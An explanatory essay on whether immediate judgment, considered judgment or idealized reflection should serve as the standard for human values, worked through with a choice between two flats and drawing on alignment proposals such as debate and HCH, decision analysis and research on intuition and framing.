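# Immediate judgment, considered judgment and idealized reflection as standards for what humans value

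## What "better according to human values" can mean

People can answer a question of value by going with a first impression, talking it over for a week, or writing down the considerations and adding them up, and these methods sometimes give different answers. Calling one answer "better according to human values" means comparing the answers with a further verdict that supposedly shows what the person really values. This verdict is the standard, which psychologists of judgment call the criterion. Philosophers, decision analysts and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have used several different standards, and an answer can be better by one and worse by another.

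### A choice between two flats

Ana is choosing between two flats. As she leaves the viewing, she prefers flat B. That evening she makes a table of pros and cons covering rent, the journey to work, noise and light. It comes out in favour of flat A, and by the end she prefers A too. She does not know which she would prefer if she fully knew what living in each is like.

Ana's preference at the door is an immediate judgment, one a person makes at once, when nobody has asked for reasons. A considered judgment is one an actual person makes after deliberating under favourable conditions, with time, information and a chance to revise. Ana's preference for A arguably counts as considered. It would count more clearly if she had slept on it and gone back for a second look, so whether a judgment is considered is partly a matter of degree.

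Idealized reflection concerns what Ana would prefer with full knowledge of both flats. It is a hypothetical process, such as thinking with complete information and unlimited time, and no actual person has reached its result. Ana cannot reach it just by trying harder. If she lived in flat A for a year, she would learn a good deal about it, but she could not spend that same year in flat B, and if she then moved to B, she would bring a year's habits with her. Any claim about what she would choose with full knowledge of both is therefore a conjecture.

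Using the table and going by feel at the door are both methods. A method produces an answer, and a standard is what someone scores that answer against. The two are easy to confuse because the same judgment can serve as both. Suppose a friend tells Ana that the table worked well, since on reflection she prefers A. The friend has scored the table against a preference that the table helped to produce. Another friend says the table led her to the wrong flat, since she loved B the moment she walked in. This friend is using Ana's first impression as the standard, so the impression is scored against itself. Either friend could be right about which flat suits Ana, but each needs a reason for using that standard other than the fact that the methods disagree.

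### Irving and Askell's definition

The same choice of standard arises in AI alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses a scheme in which developers ask people many questions about their values and train a system on the answers. This requires an account of what a correct answer would be. The paper defines human values roughly as "whatever it is that causes people to choose one option over another", but "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. It sets aside actions that might be good in an objective and universal sense, because systems cannot yet be trained to that standard.

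Without the correction, the definition would count whatever drew Ana towards B at the door. Irving and Askell add it because they expect direct answers to go wrong. People have biases and lack specialist knowledge, some questions need more thinking than anyone can do, and the right answer sometimes depends on the customs of a community. Irving and Askell then imagine the person answering without these limits, after someone has helpfully pointed out their biases, and with all the knowledge in the world and as long as they like to think. Alignment could then mean giving the answer this person would give.

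That is close to pure idealized reflection. Irving and Askell call it "reflective equilibrium", a term the philosopher John Rawls used for a more structured method. *Justice After Identity* (2026) summarizes his method as adjusting considered judgments, general principles and background theories to one another. Irving and Askell also doubt that their own version is well defined for humans, citing Sugden's remark that a human is not "a neoclassically rational entity" inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If there is no error-free Ana inside the shell, removing her errors one by one need not lead to any particular flat.

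Much therefore depends on what "suitably" means, including whose reflection counts. Irving and Askell mostly consider one person's values, because that case is hard enough, so for Ana the reflection that counts is presumably her own. But an Ana who knew everything would be a rather different person, and if her sister is going to share the flat, her sister's reflection might matter too.

Most alignment research does not specify whose values AI systems should follow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values a system should follow. The sample came from papers that cite four influential works on training AI systems with human preferences or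 feedback, which biases it towards preference-based methods. Annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, though the error would have to be large to bring the 79% figure below half.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that the usual training treats all human feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the developers then reduced their feedback to a single reward signal. In a dataset of this kind, Ana's two verdicts would be recorded only as one vote for B and one for A.

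The definition does not fix how long the reflection should last either. Ana moved from B to A after one evening. A weekday visit might move her back, and a month of thought might change her verdict again. Letting her think for an arbitrarily long time helps only if her verdict eventually settles. Irving and Askell expect disagreements between people to survive even at reflective equilibrium, but their definition leaves open whether one person's own verdicts would stop changing.

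The choice of procedure may be the hardest gap to fill. Irving and Askell contrast the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with the question of which option a person prefers in the light of some argument, and suggest that the direct question may be less accurate. But the answer to the second question can depend on the argument. An argument about rent pushes Ana towards A, and one about dark winter afternoons could push her towards B. The procedure that Irving and Askell examine in most detail is debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers before a human judge. They suspect, by their own account from intuition, that debate would correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of judges below it. If so, reflecting through debate could reduce one person's errors and enlarge another's. Deciding which of them reflection had "suitably corrected" requires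 the kind of standard that the definition was meant to provide.

### Constituting a value and giving evidence of it

Once chosen, a standard can play either of two roles. It may constitute what a person values, so that Ana's values in the matter are whatever judgment the standard produces, with no separate fact for that judgment to match. Or the judgment may be evidence of what she values, as a symptom is evidence of an illness.

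The distinction is familiar from welfare economics. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* uses it to separate theories on which satisfying preferences constitutes welfare from approaches that treat preferences only as evidence of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the first view because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, goes further and denies that satisfying even informed and rational preferences constitutes well-being.

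Suppose Ana saw flat B on a Sunday and thought the street was quiet, but lorries use it from six every weekday morning. Her mistake is easy to explain on the evidential reading. Her preference for B was evidence of what she values, but it was misleading because she formed it under poor conditions.

Now suppose that Ana's immediate judgment constitutes what she values. She prefers B at the door, so B is the flat that accords with her values, regardless of the lorries. A defender of this view can reply that Ana wanted quiet and chose a bad means to it. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, allows for such instrumental mistakes whenever a person already values something. The reply is sensible, but it changes the standard, because Ana's wish for quiet now overrules the immediate judgment that was supposed to settle what she values. If her preference for B does settle it, she can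 be mistaken about the lorries but not about which flat accords with her values.

A constitutive view can allow for more error by choosing a standard further from a person's actual preferences. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes theories on which a person's good depends on what they would desire with, for example, full information or full experience. Both of Ana's actual preferences could then be wrong, because neither is the standard. Her idealized preference still could not be wrong, because it defines what is good for her.

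The evidential reading requires somebody to show that the evidence is good. Hausman and McPherson hold that preferences remain good, though fallible, evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015) objects that they still need to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence there is. The same burden seems to apply to evidence of what Ana values, although this dispute is about what is good for her, and one could think that she can be wrong about her own good but not about her values. Anyone who treats her considered judgment as evidence of her values should be able to explain why the judgment she makes after an evening with a table is closer to them than the one she makes in a minute at the door.

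The two readings lead to different verdicts on the same AI behaviour. *Justice After Identity* takes the evidential side, holding that human preferences are relevant to alignment but are not its final standard, and that some procedure has to evaluate them. In one of its examples, designers build a model to resist a prevailing prejudice. Critics might say the model fails to represent human values because it rejects attitudes that many people hold. They have a point if people's immediate judgments constitute their values, but if those judgments are only evidence, the critics would first have to show that the prejudice is a reliable sign of what people value.

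Both readings assume that a verdict settles or indicates something definite, and this may be false for a choice that a person has never faced. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people rarely have preferences beforehand in new contexts and that they form them as they reflect. Ana may have had no view on how much extra rent a sunny kitchen is worth until she drew up the table. If so, the table did not uncover her preference, and it makes little sense to call the result accurate or inaccurate. The paper cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to think about trade-offs. Stability is desirable, but a preference could be stable because the exercise fixed it in place. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a related worry about AI systems that people consult often. If success means satisfying the preferences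 people express, a system that respects their agency looks the same as one that gets their approval by shaping what they want.

### Fast thinking, deliberate thinking and thinking in parts

The immediate and considered standards look similar to the two kinds of thinking that psychologists distinguish in dual-process theories. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) calls them Type 1 and Type 2. Type 1 processes run autonomously once triggered and make little demand on working memory. Type 2 processes rely on working memory and let a person reason about suppositions while keeping them apart from beliefs, as Ana does when she imagines a February morning in flat B. In this account, Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may revise.

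Immediate and considered judgment correspond only roughly to Type 1 and Type 2 thinking. Evans and Stanovich treat speed, consciousness and the use of rules as features that typically accompany one type or the other, and they call it a fallacy to assume that bias always comes from Type 1 thinking or that Type 2 thinking always gives correct answers. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticizes the related assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers that the other cannot. Ana, for example, might have preferred A immediately, or come to prefer B after a month.

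Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* describes reflection as stepping back from a first response and consciously reconsidering it, so taking a long time is not enough. Ana could spend two weeks daydreaming about flat B's balcony without doing either. If she stepped back, examined her liking for B and still approved of it, that would be reflective endorsement.

Deliberate thinking also need not involve decomposed reasoning, which splits a question into explicit parts, judges each part and combines the results by a stated procedure. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether deliberation pushes people towards step-by-step rules. Their 128 participants each made 60 choices between pairs of stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. About half were told to decide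 intuitively and quickly, and the rest to reflect and take their time. The deliberate group took about 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and picked the stock favoured by a simple Bayesian calculation 91% of the time, compared with 87%. Yet the mix of strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. For most people in both groups, the best-fitting model was one in which people weigh all the predictions together until they form a coherent picture.

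Nine seconds is a short deliberation, and these problems, unlike Ana's, had a best answer that could be calculated. A sample of this size could also miss a modest shift in strategy. But the result counts against assuming that people who think harder will start working through a question piece by piece without being prompted. Ana could go back to both flats, sit in each for an hour, sleep on it and then choose without scoring a single feature. Her choice would be a single overall judgment, with at least as good a claim to be a considered one as the choice based on the table.

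## How decomposed reasoning reaches a verdict

Ana's table of pros and cons is a rough version of additive multiattribute evaluation, a standard procedure in decision analysis. Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, sets out the steps. The decision maker lists the attributes that matter, evaluates each option on each attribute, and chooses a rule and scaling factors for combining the results arithmetically. Fischer contrasts this with holistic scaling, in which the person assesses each option intuitively as a whole.

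If the rule is a weighted sum, the value of an option x is

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)

where vᵢ(x) is the option's score on attribute i and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.

### The arithmetic of Ana's table

Suppose Ana leaves noise out for now and scores both flats from 0 to 10 on the commute, light and rent. Higher scores are better, so a high score for rent means a cheap flat. She is unsure how much light matters to her, so she tries two sets of weights.

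| Attribute | Flat A | Flat B | Commute-first weights | Equal weights for commute and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Light | 4 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rent | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the commute-first weights, flat A wins by 6.4 to 6.2:

V(A) = 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4

V(B) = 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2

With equal weights for commute and light, flat B wins by 6.6 to 6.0:

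V(A) = 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.0

V(B) = 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6

Both calculations use the same scores, and Ana has only moved a tenth of the total weight from the commute to light. If the weight on rent stays at 0.2, the flats tie when the commute has a weight of 0.475 and light has 0.325. The arithmetic is exact, but the verdict depends on whether the weight that matches Ana's concern for her commute is above or below 0.475, and she probably doesn't know which.

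### Where value judgments enter

The weights are the most obvious place, but they are harder to interpret than they look, because a weight means nothing apart from the scale it multiplies. Suppose Ana gives the worse flat 0 and the better one 10 on each attribute. Flat A now scores 10 for the commute, 0 for light and 10 for rent, and B scores the reverse. With the same equal weights for commute and light, A wins by 6 to 4, although B won before. The new scale has turned a one-point difference in rent into a ten-point difference, and Ana would have to lower the weight on rent to compensate. To set that weight, she needs to ask how much the difference between the ends of the rent scale matters compared with the differences between the ends of the other scales, rather than just how important rent is.

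Scores mix facts with values. The length of the journey from flat B is a fact, but the 5 that Ana gives it also reflects how much she minds travelling. If she remembered that she likes reading on the train and raised the 5 to a 6, B would win by 6.7 to 6.4 even with the commute-first weights.

The sum also uses the size of the gaps between scores. If Ana rates the flats directly, going from 5 to 8 on the commute has to be as large an improvement for her as going from 2 to 5. A ranking of the flats would not establish this assumption about the strength of her preferences. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications justify an additive function by citing only mutual preferential independence, which means, roughly, that the way a person trades some attributes off against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. These applications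 do not mention the related assumptions about strength of preference.

The verdict also depends on which attributes are on the list. Suppose Ana adds noise back with a weight of 0.2 and shrinks the other weights by a fifth. She has now heard the weekday lorries, so she gives B a 3 for quiet and A a 7. B had been ahead by 0.6 under the equal weights for commute and light, but with noise included, A wins by 6.2 to about 5.9. Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, except that Ana may not notice she has done it.

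Finally, adding the scores up is a choice. *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture notes on engineering decisions, states that an additive function allows no interaction among the attributes. Adding Ana's scores therefore assumes that the value she places on the light in flat B doesn't depend on the length of her commute. That assumption would fail if living in B meant leaving before sunrise and coming home after dark for four months of the year, because its sunny kitchen would be worth less to her than the same kitchen ten minutes from work. The notes still recommend the additive form as a first approximation for complex problems. That seems fair, since Ana can fix this particular fault by replacing "light" with "daylight while I am at home", although she first has to notice the interaction, which the table doesn't show.

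Other rules are available. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, treat the additive model as central to their field but also review nonadditive models and models that tolerate intransitive preferences. A simpler rule is to choose the flat whose worst feature is least bad. On Ana's original three attributes, A's lowest score is 4 and B's is 5, so B wins regardless of the weights.

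### Splitting a question into smaller questions

Factored cognition breaks up the thinking, whereas additive evaluation breaks an option into attributes. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organization Ought, defines it as dividing sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, and calls a program that describes how to divide a task a "recipe". Someone who asked "Which flat should Ana take?" might split it into questions such as "How would the longer commute affect her evenings?" and "How noisy is each street on a weekday?", give each question to a different person, and combine the answers.

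A subquestion can ask what to consider, as well as address part of the problem. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of running a company well. The obvious split is into areas such as hiring and finance, but one could also begin by asking what a chief executive should think about. For Ana, an early subquestion might be "What do people usually regret about the flats they chose?", and the answer might add a row to her table.

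Shah describes the factored cognition hypothesis as the claim that any task people care about can be split into easier subtasks, and those split again, until each takes a person a day, or perhaps a few minutes. This is much stronger than saying that splitting problems up is often useful. In 2020, his fellow guest, Buck Shlegeris, put the chance that the hypothesis would basically work out at 30 to 50%, and Shah could imagine settling anywhere between 20 and 80% after a day's thought.

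The best-known idealized version of decomposed reasoning is HCH, from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). The paper imagines a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. The Hugh whom the machine imitates can therefore also consult a machine, which imitates a Hugh with a machine, and so on. Christiano proposed HCH as a way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but it is also a procedure that one can follow step by step.

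In an example from Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, Hugh wants to prove a mathematical conjecture. He cannot prove it directly, but sees that he could if he had three smaller results, A, B and C, so he asks the machine for each one. The copy of Hugh asked to prove A cannot do it directly either, and asks for three results that would give him A. One of the copies at the next level finds his result easy to prove and writes out the proof. The proofs then pass back up the levels, and each copy uses the ones he receives to prove his own result, until the original Hugh has A, B and C and can prove the conjecture.

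The process ends only if the questions get smaller. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, each copy of Hugh hands the question to another copy, and none of them works on it. Christiano concedes that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition does not pick out a unique answer, even for a given human.

In the same discussion, another commenter asked what a limited version could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of thinking, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could also contain pointers to other copies, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day, which is all that any copy in the tree has, is not even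 enough to become fluent in calculus.

### What nobody splits up

Each copy of Hugh still has to decide whether he can answer his question directly, choose the subquestions if he cannot, and use the answers that come back to work out his own. Shah, in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, says that the answer at each point in the tree comes from the answers below it "plus a short bit of human reasoning". *Intuition*, an essay from a series on factored cognition, notes that the scheme by definition does not decompose this bit of reasoning, and that it happens entirely inside the person.

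Ana, at the top of such a tree, gets reports from two copies. One says that the commute from B would take three hours a week and leave her tired. The other says that she would enjoy the kitchen on most mornings. Both answers are well researched, but Ana still has to choose a flat. She could ask another copy how to weigh them, and that copy would have to either judge or pass the question on. Someone eventually has to make a judgment without breaking the question down further, though it may be a smaller and better informed judgment than the one Ana made at the door.

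In additive evaluation, a formula does the final weighing, but Ana has already made the difficult judgments in setting the weights and scores, each of which she judged whole. Decomposed reasoning and whole judgment therefore both use intuition, and it is misleading to describe the choice between them as one between calculation and intuition. They differ in what they use intuition on and in how they combine the results.

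### What splitting can gain and lose

A list makes it harder to forget things. At the door of flat B, Ana may have noticed only the sunlight, and a row marked "rent" would have reminded her to think about money. An HCH tree could cover far more, since a copy of Ana could spend a whole day on the lease. Both help only with considerations that someone thinks to ask about.

Splitting can also reduce random error, but only under certain conditions. Suppose each of Ana's scores varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of one point, and the errors are independent. With the commute-first weights, a flat's total would have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.62 points, because some of the errors cancel. The table would therefore be steadier than her overall rating of a flat if that rating also had a standard deviation of one point. It may still be too unsteady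 to rank the flats reliably, because the gap between the two totals would have a standard deviation of about 0.87 points, more than four times A's lead of 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed and the scores in the table are her averages, A would come out ahead on only about 59% of evenings.

The errors may well not be independent. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, a forum post, argues that people's values, beliefs and ways of deciding are entangled, so it is inaccurate to treat them as separate parts with some bias added. In its example, someone wants to build a tool and a colleague raises practical objections. He finds it hard to take the objections as information about the tool, because he likes the idea and it is his. The post offers no data, but the same thing could easily happen to Ana. If she already loves flat B, she may round up its score for light, decide that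 the commute is not so bad and find the rent reasonable. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, so if each score for B were a point too high, the total would be a full point too high as well.

Errors can do more damage when one step depends on another. A false lemma can invalidate every later step of a proof that relies on it, whereas a bad score for rent has only a limited effect on a weighted sum. If an answer needs ten subanswers to be right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all ten will be right about 60% of the time. If it needs a hundred, all of them will be right less than 1% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic, because people can notice when an answer looks odd and can ask the same question twice. Still, a very large tree of subquestions needs either very reliable steps or some way of catching mistakes.

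Explicit steps do make mistakes easier to catch. Ought contrasts systems built on steps that humans understand and can supervise directly with systems whose developers supervise only the final result. Ana's sister could look at the table and object that B's 5 for rent ignores the service charge. She would have much less to work with if Ana had only said that B felt right. But she can most easily check the factual part. To check the 0.3 for light, she would have to ask how much Ana cares about light, and the answer would be another judgment of the same kind.

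Some of what Ana knows may never get into the table. Perhaps flat B reminds her of a house where she was happy, or she likes the way one room leads to the next and could not explain why. She could add a row called "feel", but its score would be an overall judgment of the flat, and she might count the light twice.

Another difficulty is that the copies in a tree can share what they learn only through written answers. A copy who spends a day imagining winter mornings in flat B might come to understand something about how Ana wants to live, but if the question was about light, the report will probably discuss only light. Shah gives an example of a task that may be impossible to split for the same reason. People who know no differential geometry each get ten minutes to help solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject. None of them has time to read the book. They could divide up the chapters,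 but it is unclear whether anyone would understand enough to use what the others had read.

### Ramanujan and the street puzzle

Shah also mentions mathematicians who seem to reach answers without any steps. His example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who worked at Cambridge during the First World War. Ramanujan was given a puzzle from *The Strand Magazine*, which appears in Quanta Magazine's *Insights puzzle* (2016). A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered consecutively from 1. The task is to find the house for which the numbers to its left have the same sum as the numbers to its right.

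Ramanujan's friend P. C. Mahalanobis had solved the puzzle by trial and error, and read it to Ramanujan, who was cooking lunch. According to Mahalanobis, Ramanujan kept stirring and dictated a continued fraction, in which each denominator contains another fraction. It gave the solution for this street and for an endless series of longer ones. Ramanujan explained that the answer obviously had to be a continued fraction, and that he then asked himself which one and it came to him. Shah says this "does not sound very decomposable".

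*Intuition* replies that only the difficulty of Ramanujan's case makes it special. When someone catches a ball, their brain does something close to a physics calculation without their being aware of it. Most adults who see 8 × 5 think of 40 without consciously working it out. According to the essay, people use the word "intuition" when they cannot explain a result afterwards, and the word does not name a separate kind of thinking. All thinking consists mostly of hidden steps, and Ramanujan could carry out an unusually long series of them without noticing.

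This may well be right, but it does not follow that anyone can write the steps down. The street puzzle is a good test, because an explicit solution exists. Butcher, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, lets m be the number of houses and n the number of the special house. The condition is then

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = (n + 1) + (n + 2) + … + m

which simplifies to n² = m(m + 1)/2. Writing x for 2m + 1 and y for 2n turns this into x² − 2y² = 1, a case of what mathematicians call Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2. Cutting that fraction off at successive points gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on, and every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The pair 99 and 70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short. The pair 577 and 408 gives 288 houses, and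 the special house is number 204.

A patient reader can therefore follow a derivation of the answer line by line. But Butcher worked it out afterwards, and he says he is only guessing at what Ramanujan had in mind. His guess is a different continued fraction, which produces only the pairs that solve the puzzle. The derivation also took insight, because someone had to see that substituting x and y would turn a question about houses into Pell's equation. A person who had never met that equation would have had no reason to try the substitution.

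*Intuition* makes the same point with an example in which someone feels at once that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later. The proof cannot be the reason they first believed it. Similarly, if Ana wants flat B, she can choose equal weights for commute and light, and the table will come out in favor of it. She would then have an explicit justification for her preference, but no evidence that her mind had weighed anything in those proportions when she walked in.

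The essay presents its account as closer to a problem for factored cognition than a defense of it. It uses "primitives" to mean operations that a mind seems, to its owner, to perform in one step, and it accepts that factored cognition cannot decompose them. A scheme like HCH must either use the primitives its human already has or help them develop new ones. That usually takes talent and long experience, which a copy with an hour or a day does not have. Starting with an expert helps, but the expert's stock of primitives still cannot grow much.

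Shah is more hopeful and suggests that a large enough tree could try a great many possibilities, discover intuitions that work in practice, and rely on them for that reason. Shlegeris objects that brute search is not enough, because the plan is to train a fast AI system to imitate the slow tree, and this helps only if the problem has a shortcut the system can learn. Shah answers that if a human can solve a problem almost instantly, there must be a shortcut, though he agrees that nobody knows whether training would find it.

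In mathematics, people can check whether an intuition is right. The numbers below 204 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288, so Ramanujan's answer is right however he got it. Ana can't do a similar calculation to test her feeling that she would be happier in flat B. She can check the rent and time the journey, but to find out whether the feeling is a good guide to what she values, she has to compare it with another of her own judgments.

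## Immediate judgment as the standard

If immediate judgment is the standard, flat B was right for Ana as soon as she preferred it at the door, and her table, which favoured A, was wrong. The case for this standard is better than its apparent hastiness suggests.

One advantage of immediate judgment is that the verdict exists and can be recorded. A friend could have asked Ana which flat she preferred and written down "B", but nobody can write down what she would prefer with full knowledge of both flats. The immediate verdict is also close to what moves people to act, which is where Irving and Askell's definition of values begins. If Ana had to decide before the next viewer arrived, her first impression would probably determine her choice.

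A first impression may also contain knowledge that Ana cannot put into words. If she has rented six flats, she has learned which ones wore her down, and B might feel right because it lacks something the bad ones had in common. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) cites earlier findings that the most accurate people on difficult reasoning problems often reach the right answer intuitively. Cognitive capacity also seems to predict having a sound intuition better than it predicts correcting a faulty one. Those problems have right answers, though, and intuitions are more likely to improve when people find out whether they were right. Ana got that feedback only on the six flats she rented, not on those she turned down.

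Finally, a first impression leaves less room for rationalization. Given an evening, Ana can adjust the weights in her table until the option she wants, or the one she thinks a sensible person would want, scores highest. When she first reacts at the door, she hasn't had time to build a case or been asked for one.

### Gut feeling and the true self

In 1838, Charles Darwin drew up a table much like Ana's to decide whether to marry. His reasons against included "terrible loss of time." Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, suggest that his list looks odd to modern readers because they expect such a choice to be authentic and associate authenticity with intuition. Five experiments, mostly with American participants, support this account.

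In Experiment 1, 654 people each imagined one of twelve decisions, such as choosing a partner, a stock or a house, in which their gut feeling clearly favoured one option but a carefully weighted list rated that option a 35% match and its rival 65%. The deliberation had already happened, so participants could not favour the gut feeling just to save effort. They still thought people should rely on intuition much more in some domains, such as romance, than in others, such as investment. The more they approved of intuition, the more they leaned towards the intuitive option, even after controlling for how objective the outcomes seemed and how expert participants felt.

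In Experiment 2, 555 people read about a woman called Sarah who faced one of the same conflicts and followed either her gut or her list. On average, they rated the gut choice as much more reflective of her true self. The gap in rated authenticity tended to be larger in domains where Experiment 1 had found more support for intuition, with a correlation of 0.82 across only twelve domains. For investments and medical treatment, participants rated the list choice as more reflective of her true self.

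Sarah's gut choices might have seemed authentic only because they seemed wise. To rule this out, Experiment 3 gave 631 people stories in which the characters' gut feelings and lists agreed, and the two characters differed only in whether they followed their gut or their list. Participants still judged the character who followed her gut to be more authentic when she was choosing a partner, but not an investment.

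The last two experiments tested whether the importance of authenticity affects how people think a decision should be made. Participants read that a man called Alex thought it either extremely important or not important at all that a decision reflect his true self. In Experiment 4, with 177 people, participants said Alex should rely on intuition more when authenticity was important to him, by 1.36 points on a seven-point scale. Support for following an expert's recommendation fell by 1.5 points, and support for following an AI's fell by 1.7. Ratings of how much he should deliberate hardly changed. Experiment 5, with 526 people, specified what Alex was deciding. The effect on intuition was much smaller, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 15% in Experiment 4.

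De Neys and Raoelison found what looks like the opposite. In most of their 13 studies, people rated imaginary reasoners who either followed their intuition quickly or reflected deeply. The reasoners' past accuracy was high, low or unstated. Participants rated the deliberators higher in every condition, even in a version where both reasoners had scored 95%. When participants could win £1 by betting on one of four reasoners to solve a problem, 77% bet on the accurate deliberator and 22% on the equally accurate intuitive one. The preference held in French and Indian samples, and ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 gave similar ratings. In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) report the same overall preference among another 241 people.

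The two sets of results are compatible, because these stories concerned complex reasoning problems, and De Neys and Raoelison doubt that their finding extends to romance or taste in music. Ana's choice has elements of both kinds. Participants still preferred deliberators when they had about six seconds to answer and had to remember a visual pattern at the same time. So even people's immediate judgments favor longer thought about complex problems, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants immediate judgment to settle everything.

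People who respect deliberation may not respect the kind that uses a table like Ana's. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) studied 2,130 people in English-speaking Western samples and 697 in a Chinese one. Participants recognized two kinds of sound deliberation. "Rational" judgment follows rules and aims at utility, while "reasonable" judgment attends to context and to other people. Ana's table fits the rational kind, and talking the decision over with her sister might be closer to the reasonable kind.

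The experiments don't settle what Ana values, because they measure what people believe about intuition, and those beliefs could be wrong. Oktar and Lombrozo take no position on whether a true self exists. They also cite research showing that people think of the true self as inherently good and moral. If so, an observer who decides which of Sarah's inclinations is really hers may partly be deciding which one to approve of. People don't consistently favour intuition either, since participants in Experiment 1 said they relied on it more than they should.

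Valuing authenticity is also different from using it as evidence. Ana may want to choose her home by feel, just as many people would rather not choose a spouse by comparing scores. That gives her a reason to follow her liking for B, but it isn't evidence that living in B would suit the other things she cares about.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

The worry about rationalization has a well-known basis in moral psychology, the social intuitionist model that Jonathan Haidt proposed in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In this model, a moral judgment usually starts with an intuition, a feeling of approval or disapproval that arrives without awareness of the steps behind it. The person judges accordingly and only then looks for reasons, often to persuade someone else. Those reasons may change a listener's mind, mainly by prompting a new intuition. Just learning what one's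 friends think can have the same effect. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict against their intuition, or find a new intuition by imagining another person's position, but he thinks both are fairly rare.

Haidt opens with a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They then mention dangers the story has ruled out, such as inbreeding, and many end up saying that they know it is wrong but can't explain why. Some of them may not believe that no harm would follow, in which case they do have a reason. Still, the speed of the verdict and the search for reasons that follows fit his account well.

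If people usually come up with their stated reasons after reaching a verdict, a considered judgment may often be an immediate judgment with better arguments behind it. Asking Ana to explain why she prefers B would then reveal little about her actual reasons, and experiments suggest that it could even change her preference. This weakens the case for considered judgment, the main rival to the immediate standard.

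It does much less to show that the immediate verdict is right. A reason found afterwards can still be a good one, just as a proof is no worse for coming after a hunch. Haidt's model also treats first impressions as partly social. If Ana's sister gasped with pleasure when the door of flat B opened, some of Ana's delight may have come from her sister. And Ana's table came out against the flat she liked, which would be unexpected if she had only been defending her first impression.

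### Two questions about the same bets

A more serious difficulty is that people can give conflicting immediate verdicts on the same options. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200, but by 22% of another group when the description said that 400 would die. The order in which moral cases are presented can also change people's verdicts, even those of professional philosophers.

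The evidence on mood is weaker. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported in 1983 that people were more satisfied with their lives when interviewers phoned on sunny days. Thirty years later, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable effect of the weather in data from more than a million Americans.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced a sharper conflict in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), because the same person gave both answers. One pair of bets looked like this:

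| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Participants chose between the bets in several such pairs. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

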